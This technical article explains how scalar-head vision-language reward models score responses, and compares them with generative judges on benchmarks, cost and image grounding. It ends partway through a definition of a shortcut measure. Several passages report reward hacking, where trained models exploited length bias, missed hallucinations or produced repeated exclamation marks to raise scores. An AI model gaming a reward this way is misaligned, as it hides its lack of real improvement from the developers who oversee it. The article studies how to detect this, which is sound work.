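# Explaining the Scores of Vision-Language Reward Models with a Scalar Head

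## What a scalar reward head computes and what it leaves out

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another model. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or a stronger model picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They use its scores where asking a judge every time would cost too much. When prompts contain pictures, developers usually build the reward model from a vision-language model, which joins a language model to an encoder that turns images into tokens the language model can process.

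In a common design, a small layer at the end of the network, called the scalar reward head, outputs a single number. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this design standard for vision-language models. A model that scores this way, without writing any text, is a discriminative reward model. Generative reward models write out their verdict, and critique-based ones write a critique and use it to help score the response. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes discriminative models as simple and efficient to run but limited in interpretability. A user sees only the scores, such as 2.1 for one response and 0.7 for another. Explaining them requires knowing something about how the network computes them and what they do and don't mean as a result of training.

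### From the picture to the number

Suppose a user uploads a street photograph, asks how many bicycles are in it, and gets the response "Three, all leaning against the railing." The backbone, the pretrained model that the head is attached to, is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures below are from the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The model first resizes the photograph so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches. A 32-layer encoder turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. Most of the layers relate a patch only to others within a window of at most 112 by 112 pixels, but four work across the whole picture, so the numbers for each patch also contain some information about the rest of the picture. A projector then joins each block of four adjacent patches and passes it through a two-layer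 network. This turns the 1,024 patches into 256 visual tokens, each a list of 3,584 numbers, the same length that the language model uses for a word.

The language model receives these tokens together with the question and the response, as one sequence. Each token has a hidden state, a list of 3,584 numbers, which each of the model's 28 decoder layers updates with information only from earlier tokens. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* that text placed after the visual tokens therefore cannot influence them. If the picture comes first, its hidden states are the same whether the response contains "three bicycles" or "five bicycles". Any comparison of that claim with the picture has to happen at the text tokens, and only the last token can draw on the entire sequence.

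The reward head takes over at that last token. It multiplies each of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

r = w·h + b

The reward head has a single row of 3,584 weights, the vector w, which is the reward direction. It replaces the layer that predicts the next token, which has one such row for each of 151,646 vocabulary entries, about 540 million weights in all. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers following the standard recipe discard the outputs at every token before the last, both in training and in use.

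Reward heads differ in which hidden states they take as input, so anyone explaining a score should check this. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) averages the states of all tokens. Li and colleagues average only the response tokens, at a layer some way below the top. Zhou and colleagues, who score generated images, replaced the plain linear head with one that uses the visual tokens directly. On a benchmark of image comparisons, their accuracy on safety rose from 81.1% to 92.1% with ties left out, but accuracy on whether the image matches its caption fell from 68.6% to 66.2%. The plain head apparently misses some visual information, though how much this matters varies by task.

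### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Developers set the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model that turns the results of matches into ratings of the players. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the form that reward modeling uses. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

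where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The loss on one training pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. Only the reward gap, the difference between the two scores, enters the formula.

If response A scores 2.1 and response B scores 0.7, the gap is 1.4, the preference probability is σ(1.4), or about 0.80, and the loss is about 0.22 when the annotator preferred A. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.62 and the correction to the weights about four times as strong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: each response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 0.80 means that about four in five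 annotators would pick A, not that A has an 80% chance of having counted the bicycles correctly.

Adding 3 to the score of every response to this prompt would change the scores to 5.1 and 3.7 but leave the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. More generally, if r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), where f(x) depends only on the prompt, then f(x) cancels in every comparison between responses to x. Rafailov and colleagues treat two such reward functions as equivalent and show that they imply the same preferences and, under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the same optimal policy. Training the reward model on comparisons therefore determines the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their overall level. The best answer to one question may get the same score as the worst answer to another, and Li and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.8 has no stable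 meaning across prompts, candidate pools or checkpoints.

A real network still gives each prompt some level, and shared weights may make that level informative by accident, but the loss does not constrain it. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), if annotators only compared poems with poems and code with code, there is no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Sun, Shen and Ton contrast reward modeling with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models each took part in more than 26,000 matches on average, whereas a response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, with one other response. They argue for also annotating pairs from different prompts, which would constrain the levels relative to one another, but few recipes do this.

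Gaps from different checkpoints cannot be compared without knowing how each loss scales them. Li and colleagues multiply the gap by 0.1 inside the loss, so in their model a gap of 1.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.53.

### From LLaVA-RLHF to Skywork-VL Reward

In 2023, Sun, Shen and colleagues brought the design from text-only language models to vision-language models with LLaVA-RLHF, described in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They collected 10,000 human preferences for about $3,000, projected the last token's output to a scalar, and used that scalar as the reward for training a vision-language model. In January 2025, Zang and colleagues released IXC-2.5-Reward, which extended the design to video and a much wider range of tasks. For the preference pairs they built themselves, they mostly used GPT-4o or automatic checkers instead of human judges.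 They froze the image encoder and the projector and trained only the language model and the head.

*Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed the same year, and its recipe is fairly typical of the whole family. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and replaced the next-word layer with a fully connected layer on the last token's hidden state. They pooled three public preference datasets, removed duplicates and ambiguous judgments, and added their own comparisons on mathematics and science problems. This left about 190,000 pairs, some 70% of them with images. They froze the encoder and trained the projector, the language model and the head. They trained in two stages of two epochs each, first on image data alone at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, then with text-only pairs mixed in at 10⁻⁶. They excluded near-ties, and they state that the loss trains the model to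 rank responses relative to each other but does not calibrate absolute scores.

Later models change the data and the backbone more than the head. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear head on Qwen3-VL-8B with 929,000 pairs. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the same construction to video, again with a frozen encoder. Qwen3-VL keeps the sequence of encoder, projector and language model, but it also feeds features from several encoder layers into the language model at several depths (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), which matters for tracing visual information. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *MSRL* that the field has meanwhile shifted its focus towards generative reward models.

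### One gap, several possible reasons

Return to the gap of 1.4, and suppose for illustration that one could split it into contributions from separate qualities.

| Contribution to the gap | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Visual accuracy | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Style | −0.4 | 0 |
| Length | 0 | +1.6 |
| Reward gap | +1.4 | +1.4 |

In the first pair the winning response describes the picture better and is somewhat clumsily written. In the second pair the winner is slightly less accurate and a good deal longer. Both gaps give a preference probability of 0.80 and a loss of 0.22. If the annotators chose the higher-scoring response in both pairs, training treats the two as equally well learned, and a user who reads only the scores cannot tell them apart. (The table assumes that contributions simply add up. The score does add up along the reward direction, but whether its parts line up with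 qualities that people can name is a separate matter.)

Two losses of information cause this. The first occurs in the label, before training begins. An annotator who picks A may have noticed a miscounted bicycle or a friendlier tone, but the dataset records only "A". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this for text. It assumes that every comparison involves a list of qualities z and a list of weights that change from case to case; in a factual question, accuracy far outweighs politeness. The Bradley-Terry label contains neither list, so the model has to rely on regularities across the dataset. If most chosen responses happen to be detailed and polite, it can learn to reward detail and politeness where they are irrelevant.

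Multimodal datasets contain many such regularities. Zhang and colleagues observe that in one human-ranked dataset the chosen responses often come from the stronger models, so a model's writing style predicts the label. In the data for IXC-2.5-Reward, a single model wrote the rejected responses, so that model's style also predicts the label. A pattern that predicts the label but isn't what makes a response good is called a shortcut.

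Sometimes the reason for a preference was available, but training discarded it. The annotators for LLaVA-RLHF chose the response with fewer hallucinations (claims that the image does not support) or, in case of a tie, the more helpful one. Sun and colleagues then trained one reward model on both kinds of judgment. One of the public datasets used to train Skywork-VL Reward often includes written explanations of its judgments, but the pairwise loss does not use them.

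The head also loses information, because it reduces a hidden state of 3,584 numbers to one score. The state can therefore change in 3,583 independent directions without changing the score. The hidden state may well encode the number of bicycles, the tone and the length separately, but the dot product adds together their components along w and discards the rest.

Anyone with access to the weights can run the model again and inspect the hidden state to study what the head merged, but they can't recover what the label omitted, because the model doesn't contain it. For example, an analyst can discover that length raised the score, but would need new data to find out whether the annotators cared about length.

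### Where the scores go

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, group the uses of reward models into three categories: training models with reinforcement learning, selecting among answers at inference time, and curating data. The lack of a reason for the score causes different problems in each.

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model towards its high-scoring responses, so it learns whatever raises the score. Sun and colleagues found in early experiments that their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the responses of the model they were training. This allowed reward hacking, in which scores rise but human judges see no improvement. They then gave the reward model image captions to check responses against, and penalised length because longer answers contained more hallucinations. Zang and colleagues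 removed training pairs whose chosen response was much longer than the rejected one. Without this filter, the trained model's benchmark results went up, which they attributed to automatic judges that overrate long answers. So the trained model had picked up the reward model's preference for length, and the benchmark scored this as progress. A developer who knew that length was behind the rising scores could have stopped the run early.

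Best-of-N sampling is a less demanding use of the reward model. A model generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response is selected. Because all candidates share a prompt, the undetermined level of the scores cancels and only their order matters. Anyone who has to defend the choice still needs to know why that response scored highest. Being the longest of sixteen responses and being the only one with the right number of bicycles are very different reasons for showing an answer to a user.

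The level of the scores can shift from prompt to prompt, which causes trouble when data is filtered, because a filter often applies one threshold to many prompts. When preparing Skywork-VL Reward, Wang and colleagues replaced chosen responses that a preliminary reward model scored low, a rule that compares scores across prompts. Zhang and colleagues use a safer rule and keep a pair when the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Thresholds can work in practice, and Zang and colleagues report that low scores were strongly associated with hallucinated answers, empty answers and mismatched images. They also report that average scores differ between task domains, so a single threshold could discard good examples from a low-scoring domain. A reason attached to each discarded example would show whether the example was bad or its domain just scores low.

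### What would count as an explanation

Zang and colleagues show low-scoring examples in a figure, with a short note on what is wrong with each. According to the caption, human experts wrote the notes. The notes may be entirely accurate about the errors, but they are no evidence of what lowered the scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation of a reward model's score must therefore identify what affected the score. An explanation can be true of the image and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that in vision-language tasks, a model can reach the correct conclusion by a different route from the one a correct explanation describes. For example, if response A counted the bicycles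 correctly but scored higher because it was longer, then "A scored higher because it counted the bicycles correctly" is unfaithful, even though the count is right. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case because it encourages unwarranted trust.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and establishing it requires a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this requirement explicitly and notes that some explanation methods give the same output after someone has randomised the model's weights, so they cannot be describing the model. For the bicycles, one such test is to correct the count in B, keep its length the same, and score it again. If the gap stays at 1.4, the explanation was wrong.

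The intended scope of an explanation also matters. It may cover one decision, such as why A beat B on this photograph, or a general tendency, such as scoring longer responses higher. Neither kind of explanation can be inferred from the other. A model that strongly favors longer responses on average may still have ranked this pair on the bicycle count, and a hundred pairs ranked on accuracy do not rule out a preference for length that appears only when both answers are accurate. Someone answering a complaint about a single ranking needs the explanation of that decision, while someone about to run reinforcement learning needs to know the general tendencies, because thousands of small updates will expose and amplify them.

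## Deciding whether a single score is enough

A developer who needs reasons as well as rankings can use a reward model that writes text. A critique-based model gives a number and a paragraph for each response, while a generative model, often called a judge, usually receives both responses together and writes which one is better. For the two answers about the bicycles, a scalar head returns 2.1 and 0.7. A critique-based model might add that response A says there are three bicycles and that the picture shows three. A judge might write a comparison of the two counts and end with "1", for the first response. This text may not reflect what decided the verdict, but it gives a reviewer claims to check against the photograph.

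Some judges write no reasons. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, used for the model Seed-1.5-VL, that outputs only "1" or "2". This is less informative than a reward gap, because a gap also has a size.

### Two benchmarks

Researchers compare these designs on pairs of responses, each with a known winner. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the winner, and guessing gives 50%.

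VL-RewardBench, from late 2024, has three groups of tasks, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists as general instructions, hallucination detection and reasoning. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, while macro accuracy averages the accuracies of the three groups. The choice matters because hallucination pairs make up about 60% of the benchmark, judging by published scores. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-VL Reward beats IXC-2.5-Reward by 73.0% to 66.2% on overall accuracy, but only by 68.8% to 68.6% on macro accuracy. Skywork-VL Reward is much better on hallucination detection and IXC-2.5-Reward on general instructions.

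*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is larger and broader, with 5,211 pairs covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. For the knowledge questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so that writing style would not reveal which was correct. Experts then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers, and the researchers discarded the 40% of samples in which that reasoning was flawed.

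The safety pairs are much simpler. In half of them, the prompt is a photograph of a person with a question such as whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is always "unclear", so a model can get all of these pairs right just by favoring that word. In the other half, the question is whether a meme is mean, and the two responses are "yes" and "no".

### The same data for every design

Published reward models differ in their backbones and training data, so comparing their scores reveals little about the designs themselves. In September 2025, Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed most of these differences by training each type of model on about 200,000 preference pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the default backbone. They used GPT-4o to write example reasoning for the models that needed it. The best-performing generative model was R1-Reward, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict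 and had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task | Scalar head | Critique-based | Judge, verdict only | R1-Reward before reinforcement learning | R1-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multimodal RewardBench, average** | 64.5 | 63.9 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 82.2 |
| General correctness | 65.1 | 54.8 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 77.5 |
| General preference | 62.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
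| Knowledge | 69.5 | 62.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics | 78.5 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 83.1 |
| Coding | 49.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Safety/bias | 42.9 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Visual questions | 84.3 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| **VL-RewardBench, average** | 75.6 | 62.8 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| Reasoning | 68.6 | 56.9 | 65.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Hallucination | 78.4 | 66.1 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 85.7 |
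| General | 79.8 | 65.3 | 77.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 |

The paper also gives "overall" scores of 70.0 for the scalar model and 76.8 for R1-Reward. Each is the mean of the model's two benchmark averages, which obscures that R1-Reward leads by 17.7 points on Multimodal RewardBench while the scalar model leads by 4.2 on VL-RewardBench.

That smaller lead may depend on the head's design. In the paper's separate tests of head design, a single linear layer averaged 70.3 on VL-RewardBench, while the best two-layer head averaged 75.6. A linear head would therefore probably have scored slightly below R1-Reward.

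Two categories account for most of the 17.7-point lead. The benchmark average weights its seven rows equally, so safety/bias contributes 8.1 points and coding 4.3. Zhang, Yang and colleagues believe that judges do better in these categories mainly because of knowledge the backbone already had, and that a scalar model would not necessarily be worse if its training data covered them. One of their results supports this: before any training on preferences, the verdict-only judge scored 77.6 on safety/bias and 59.6 on coding, well above the trained scalar model on both.

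For coding, though, this can't be the full explanation. R1-Reward scored only 57.4 before reinforcement learning and 79.6 after it, so most of its advantage appeared during that stage. The backbone may already have had the relevant knowledge, but the judge needed reinforcement learning to use it.

The safety/bias gap, 42.9 against 99.6, is the largest in the table and probably the least informative. Li and colleagues found that their scalar heads scored 99.8 on this category with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 18.7 with an 8-billion one. Both heads were trained on the same kind of data, edited image captions with no safety content. The correlation between score and response length had opposite signs in the two heads, and Li and colleagues call the category a length artifact. They also note that the public release of the benchmark leaves out the meme pairs. Testing on that release therefore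 measures only whether a model favors "unclear". IXC-2.5-Reward, which also has a scalar head, scores 89.9 on safety in the tables of Chen, Huang and colleagues, so using a scalar head doesn't prevent a high score.

Before reinforcement learning, R1-Reward roughly fits the claim by Zhang, Yang and colleagues that the scalar model is generally comparable or better on visual questions, general tasks and hallucination. After reinforcement learning, R1-Reward leads the scalar model by 7.3 points on hallucination and by about 12 on both general categories of Multimodal RewardBench.

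The critique-based model did worst among the trained models on VL-RewardBench, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute to the quality of the critiques. The original version of the design learned from human-written critiques and performed slightly better, but these are hard to collect at scale. The design still has one practical advantage over a judge. It critiques and scores each response separately, so it needs no pairwise comparisons.

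### What the extra text costs

In April 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues measured how long several trained models took to process the full VL-RewardBench on one Nvidia H20 GPU, averaging five runs for each. Skywork-VL Reward took 0.216 GPU-hours. Three generative models took longer: UnifiedReward took 0.399, LLaVA-Critic 0.423, and UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons at greater length, 0.518.

The generative models therefore take 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, which is less than one might expect from models that write text. This is partly because images take up much of the input. A scalar head processes the image once for each response, while a judge that sees both responses together processes it once per pair, which offsets some of the time it spends writing.

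(The same measurements put the critique-based MM-RLHF-Reward at 0.218 GPU-hours, almost the same as Skywork-VL Reward. This is hard to reconcile with writing a critique of every response, so it is not a safe estimate of what critiques cost.)

The factor of two applies to one comparison of two responses in which the judge's output is fairly short. Longer reasoning raises it, because a judge generates text one token at a time. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trains a judge that describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against the descriptions and then scores the responses, using up to 6,144 tokens per judgment. The GPU-hour measurements do not include R1-Reward, which scores 82.2 on Multimodal RewardBench, so it may well need more than twice the GPU time of a scalar model.

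More candidates raise the cost faster. To rank N responses, a scalar head needs N passes, but a judge that compares every pair needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. If the judge costs k times as much as the scalar head on a single pair, it costs k(N − 1) times as much on N responses. With k between 1.8 and 2.4, that gives a factor of about 5.5 to 7 for four candidates and 28 to 36 for sixteen. (This assumes that the judges in the GPU-hour measurements made one comparison per pair.)

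A knockout tournament avoids most of this growth, since it needs only N − 1 comparisons to find a winner. The factor then stays below 2k, or about 5, for any number of candidates, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. Showing the judge all candidates at once takes even less compute, but some judges are less accurate this way. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Judge Once* with sets of four responses to questions about images. GPT-5 picked the best response in 87.1% of cases with pairwise comparisons and 87.5% with a single prompt, but R1-Reward fell from 58.8% to 40.0%.

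A careful user also runs each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because judges often favor the response in a particular position. This doubles the computation again. Before Kumar and colleagues trained against this bias, their model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although the correct answers were evenly split. A scalar head that scores each response separately can't have this bias, because it receives only one response at a time.

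Sampling more judgments is a poor use of computation. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) compared a majority vote over nine judgments with a single judgment. Voting raised accuracy by about 0.8 to 1.2 points for the GPT and Gemini models tested and did not measurably improve it for Qwen3-VL.

### Scoring all candidates in one pass

Scalar heads have an inefficiency of their own, because they process the same image again for every response. Yang, Ma and colleagues remove it by putting the prompt and all N responses into one sequence, with a special token between responses. The model runs once. A small two-layer head then takes the hidden state at the last token of each response and outputs that response's score. The training loss for a set with a known best response is

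L = −log [exp(r_best) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N))]

For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With more, it pushes the best response above all the others at once.

The speed-up from joint scoring depends on how much of the sequence the image or video takes up. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, with the 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 as backbone, joint scoring was about 1.9 times as fast as separate scoring for two responses. For four responses, it was about 2.0 times as fast on images and up to 3.9 times as fast on video. In a test with 30 videos, the time for joint scoring stayed almost constant from 2 to 16 responses, while the time for separate scoring grew in proportion to the number of responses. Molmo2 uses far more tokens for a video than for an image, but Qwen3-VL used more for images in the same benchmarks, so developers should measure the speed-up on the backbone they plan to use.

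With the same 73,000 training samples, joint scoring also raised Molmo2's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8%. Qwen3-VL-4B's average rose only from 63.0% to 65.1%. Its gains came from video and from picking the best of four responses, while separate scoring was better on all three benchmarks of image pairs. Yang, Ma and colleagues tested accuracy with at most four responses, so the accuracy of joint scoring at sixteen is unknown, even though its running time stayed constant.

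Unlike a separate score, a joint score can depend on the other responses and their order. Each token can use information only from what comes before it, so the first response is scored without reference to the others, while each later response's score can depend on all the responses before it. For example, "three bicycles" might score 2.1 after "five bicycles" but 1.6 after a better answer or when it comes first. Yang, Ma and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to discourage the model from favoring a position, but the architecture still allows order to affect the scores.

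With separate scoring, the scores of two responses to the same prompt remain comparable even if the developer computed them a month apart. With joint scoring, they are comparable only within one set of candidates, because the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each set, not just for each prompt. A developer therefore can't store a joint score as a property of a response. Adding a weak candidate could also change the ranking of the others. An explanation of a joint score has to cover the other candidates and their order in the input too.

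These restrictions matter less in reinforcement learning, where the model generates a new group of responses to each prompt during training. Yang, Ma and colleagues trained Molmo2 with four responses per prompt. Joint scores raised its win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions, from 54.6% to 60.2%, while the best of four setups with separate scores raised it only to 55.8%. Two of those four setups ended in reward hacking, including one in which the model answered every input with repeated exclamation marks.

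### Scores up to October 2026

Hu and colleagues released Multimodal RewardBench 2 in December 2025. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. The model being tested must judge each pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. Human annotators agree with each other on more than 90% of the pairs.

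The table gives the date at which each source published the score. VL-RewardBench figures are macro averages.

| Model | Type | Date and source | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Scalar | January 2025, Zang and colleagues | 70.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General judge | February 2025, Yasunaga and colleagues | – | 72.0 | – |
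| R1-Reward | Judge with reasoning | September 2025, Zhang, Yang and colleagues | 71.4 | 82.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General judge | December 2025, Hu and colleagues | – | – | 76.3 |
| MJ1 | Judge with reasoning | March 2026, Kumar and colleagues | – | – | 77.0 |
| GPT-5 | General judge | April 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues | 75.0 | 64.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General judge | April 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues | 70.5 | 82.4 | – |
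| Joint scoring, Molmo2-4B | Scalar | April 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues | 82.2 | 73.2 | – |
| VL-MDR | Several named scores | April 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues | 71.8 | 69.0 | – |
| Linear head on frozen Qwen3-VL-32B | Scalar | October 2026, Li and colleagues | 64.9 | 73.3 | 59.9 |

Small differences between rows from different sources mean little. Chen, Huang and colleagues report a Multimodal RewardBench score of 65.7 for Skywork-VL Reward, while Yang, Ma and colleagues report 74.2. Some of this variation may come from the missing meme pairs, which Li and colleagues also lacked.

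The 82.2% for joint scoring on VL-RewardBench needs particular caution because test questions may have leaked into the training data. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, note that VL-RewardBench includes samples from two public datasets, POVID and RLAIF-V, and they removed the overlapping questions before training their own judges. Yang, Ma and colleagues list both datasets among their training data. When they increased their training set from 73,000 samples to the full 436,000, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 82.2% on VL-RewardBench but fell from 73.8% to 73.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, but a larger share of relevant training data might too.

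On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Qwen3-VL-32B scores 64.6 when prompted as a judge and 59.9 with the linear head of Li and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scalar head, since Li and colleagues left the backbone unchanged and trained only a few thousand weights, without human preferences. Hu and colleagues found a similar advantage for strong general models. UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on preferences, picked the better generated image in 59.8% of cases, compared with 50.4% for its backbone without that training. The newer and larger Qwen3-VL-32B reached 64.1% with no preference training. None of the general judges in the table is newer than 2025, so it would be worth testing a current one before choosing.

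### Two uses

Suppose a team has a million prompts with four candidate responses each and wants to keep the best response for training. A scalar head needs 4 million passes. A judge that compares every pair needs 6 million comparisons, or 12 million if it sees each pair in both orders. If the scalar run takes 1,000 GPU-hours, the judge would take about 5,500 to 7,200 based on the H20 measurements, or twice that with both orders. Nobody will read 6 million explanations, so the main reason to use the judge would be accuracy, and on many tasks the gain would be small.

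The scalar head is the better choice here, except for code. Its 49.3% accuracy on coding pairs is no better than guessing, so the team should send those prompts to a judge or run the code. The team should also have a judge compare a few thousand randomly chosen pairs in both orders, then sort the disagreements by task and response length. If the scalar head keeps choosing the longer response where the judge does not, the team has found a problem that would otherwise have affected the whole training set. Joint scoring is an option if the prompts contain video and the team only needs the best of every four candidates, but not if it wants to store the scores and compare them with those of candidates it generates later.

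Suppose users have complained about 300 rankings and someone has to review them. Computation hardly matters, since the slowest of the three generative models took about half a GPU-hour for an entire benchmark. The reviewer can use the strongest available judge, ask it for full reasoning, have it compare the answers in both orders and set aside every case where the verdict changes.

A person should still make the final decision. At 77% accuracy, a judge would get about 70 of 300 cases wrong, and disputed cases are probably harder than average. Judges also rely on shortcuts. In Multimodal RewardBench 2 pairs where only one response contained an image, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 88.2% of the time when they preferred that response, but only 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only one. The judge's written reasons are useful mainly because they show the reviewer what to check,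 such as a count of three bicycles.

The reviewer also needs to know what the complaint is about. If a user claims that the wrong response won, a judge can help settle it. If the user asks why the deployed scalar model ranked the responses as it did, the reviewer has to test that model itself, because a judge is a different model and may have reached the same verdict for another reason.

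## Testing whether the score depends on the image

A scalar head returns a score whether or not the image affected it. A model that ignored the street photograph could still score "three bicycles" at 2.1 and "five bicycles" at 0.7, the same scores that a model using the photograph might give. Kumar and colleagues call this visual grounding failure, in which a model judges better than chance although its scores barely change with the image. It is the first thing to test for in a vision-language reward model, because if the image had no effect, every explanation that cites the bicycles in the photograph is unfaithful.

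Training makes it likely that the score will depend too little on the image. Both responses in a training pair come with the same image, so the image alone can't predict which one the annotator preferred. The image helps only if the model compares it with what each response claims. If some feature of the text already predicts the label, the model can reduce its loss without making that comparison.

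### Three datasets that a model can learn without images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how far this goes in scalar reward models. They put a linear head on InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, froze its image encoder and trained the rest for one epoch with the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained a separate model on each of three preference datasets:

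- VLFeedback has about 79,000 training instructions with four responses each, which GPT-4V compared.
- POVID has about 16,000. Its makers produced the rejected responses by inserting hallucinations into correct answers.
- RLHF-V has about 5,000. People corrected the errors in a model's responses.

They then tested every model on held-out pairs from all three. The figures are accuracies in percent.

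| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy is 91.4 when a model is tested on the dataset it was trained on and 68.1 when it is tested on a different one. The model trained on POVID ranks every POVID test pair correctly but does slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this drop. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8 on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3 for one trained on the full set.

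Li, Wen and colleagues then removed the images during training, during testing, or both, and tested each model on its own dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |

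A model trained with images scores only 2.8 points lower when tested without them. A model trained and tested without images does almost as well as one given images at both stages, so using the image barely improves performance on these datasets.

Raw accuracy makes such comparisons hard to read, because guessing already gives 50%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this when they test how well models answer questions without the image. If c is the accuracy of guessing, the share of real ability that survives is

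(accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

For the models of Li, Wen and colleagues this is (88.5 − 50) / (91.4 − 50), or 93%.

### Irrelevant detail as a mark of the wrong answer

POVID shows where a text-only shortcut can come from. Its makers often added descriptive detail unrelated to the question when they inserted hallucinations into correct answers. Suppose the question is how many bicycles there are, the chosen response is "Three", and the rejected one is "Five, next to a woman selling flowers". A model that lowers the score for any unrequested description ranks this pair correctly without counting the bicycles. If the correct answer also mentions the flower seller, who is in the picture, the shortcut stops working. Li, Wen and colleagues created such a test by slightly rewording both responses of a POVID pair, and neither the standard model nor the text-only one scored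 the correct response higher.

Length explains only a small part of the text-only accuracy, which stayed high after the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. They argue that removing such patterns by hand is impractical, since even large, varied datasets contain shortcuts that people don't notice.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To find out how strongly a model relies on such patterns, Li, Wen and colleagues defined a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation. It takes four steps:

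1. Train the standard reward model on one dataset, with images.
2. Train a second model from the same starting weights on the same pairs without images. Whatever this model learns has to come from the text.
3. Run the text-only model on a test set from a different dataset and divide the pairs into those it ranks correctly and those it gets wrong.
4. Measure the standard model's accuracy on each group, with images, and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

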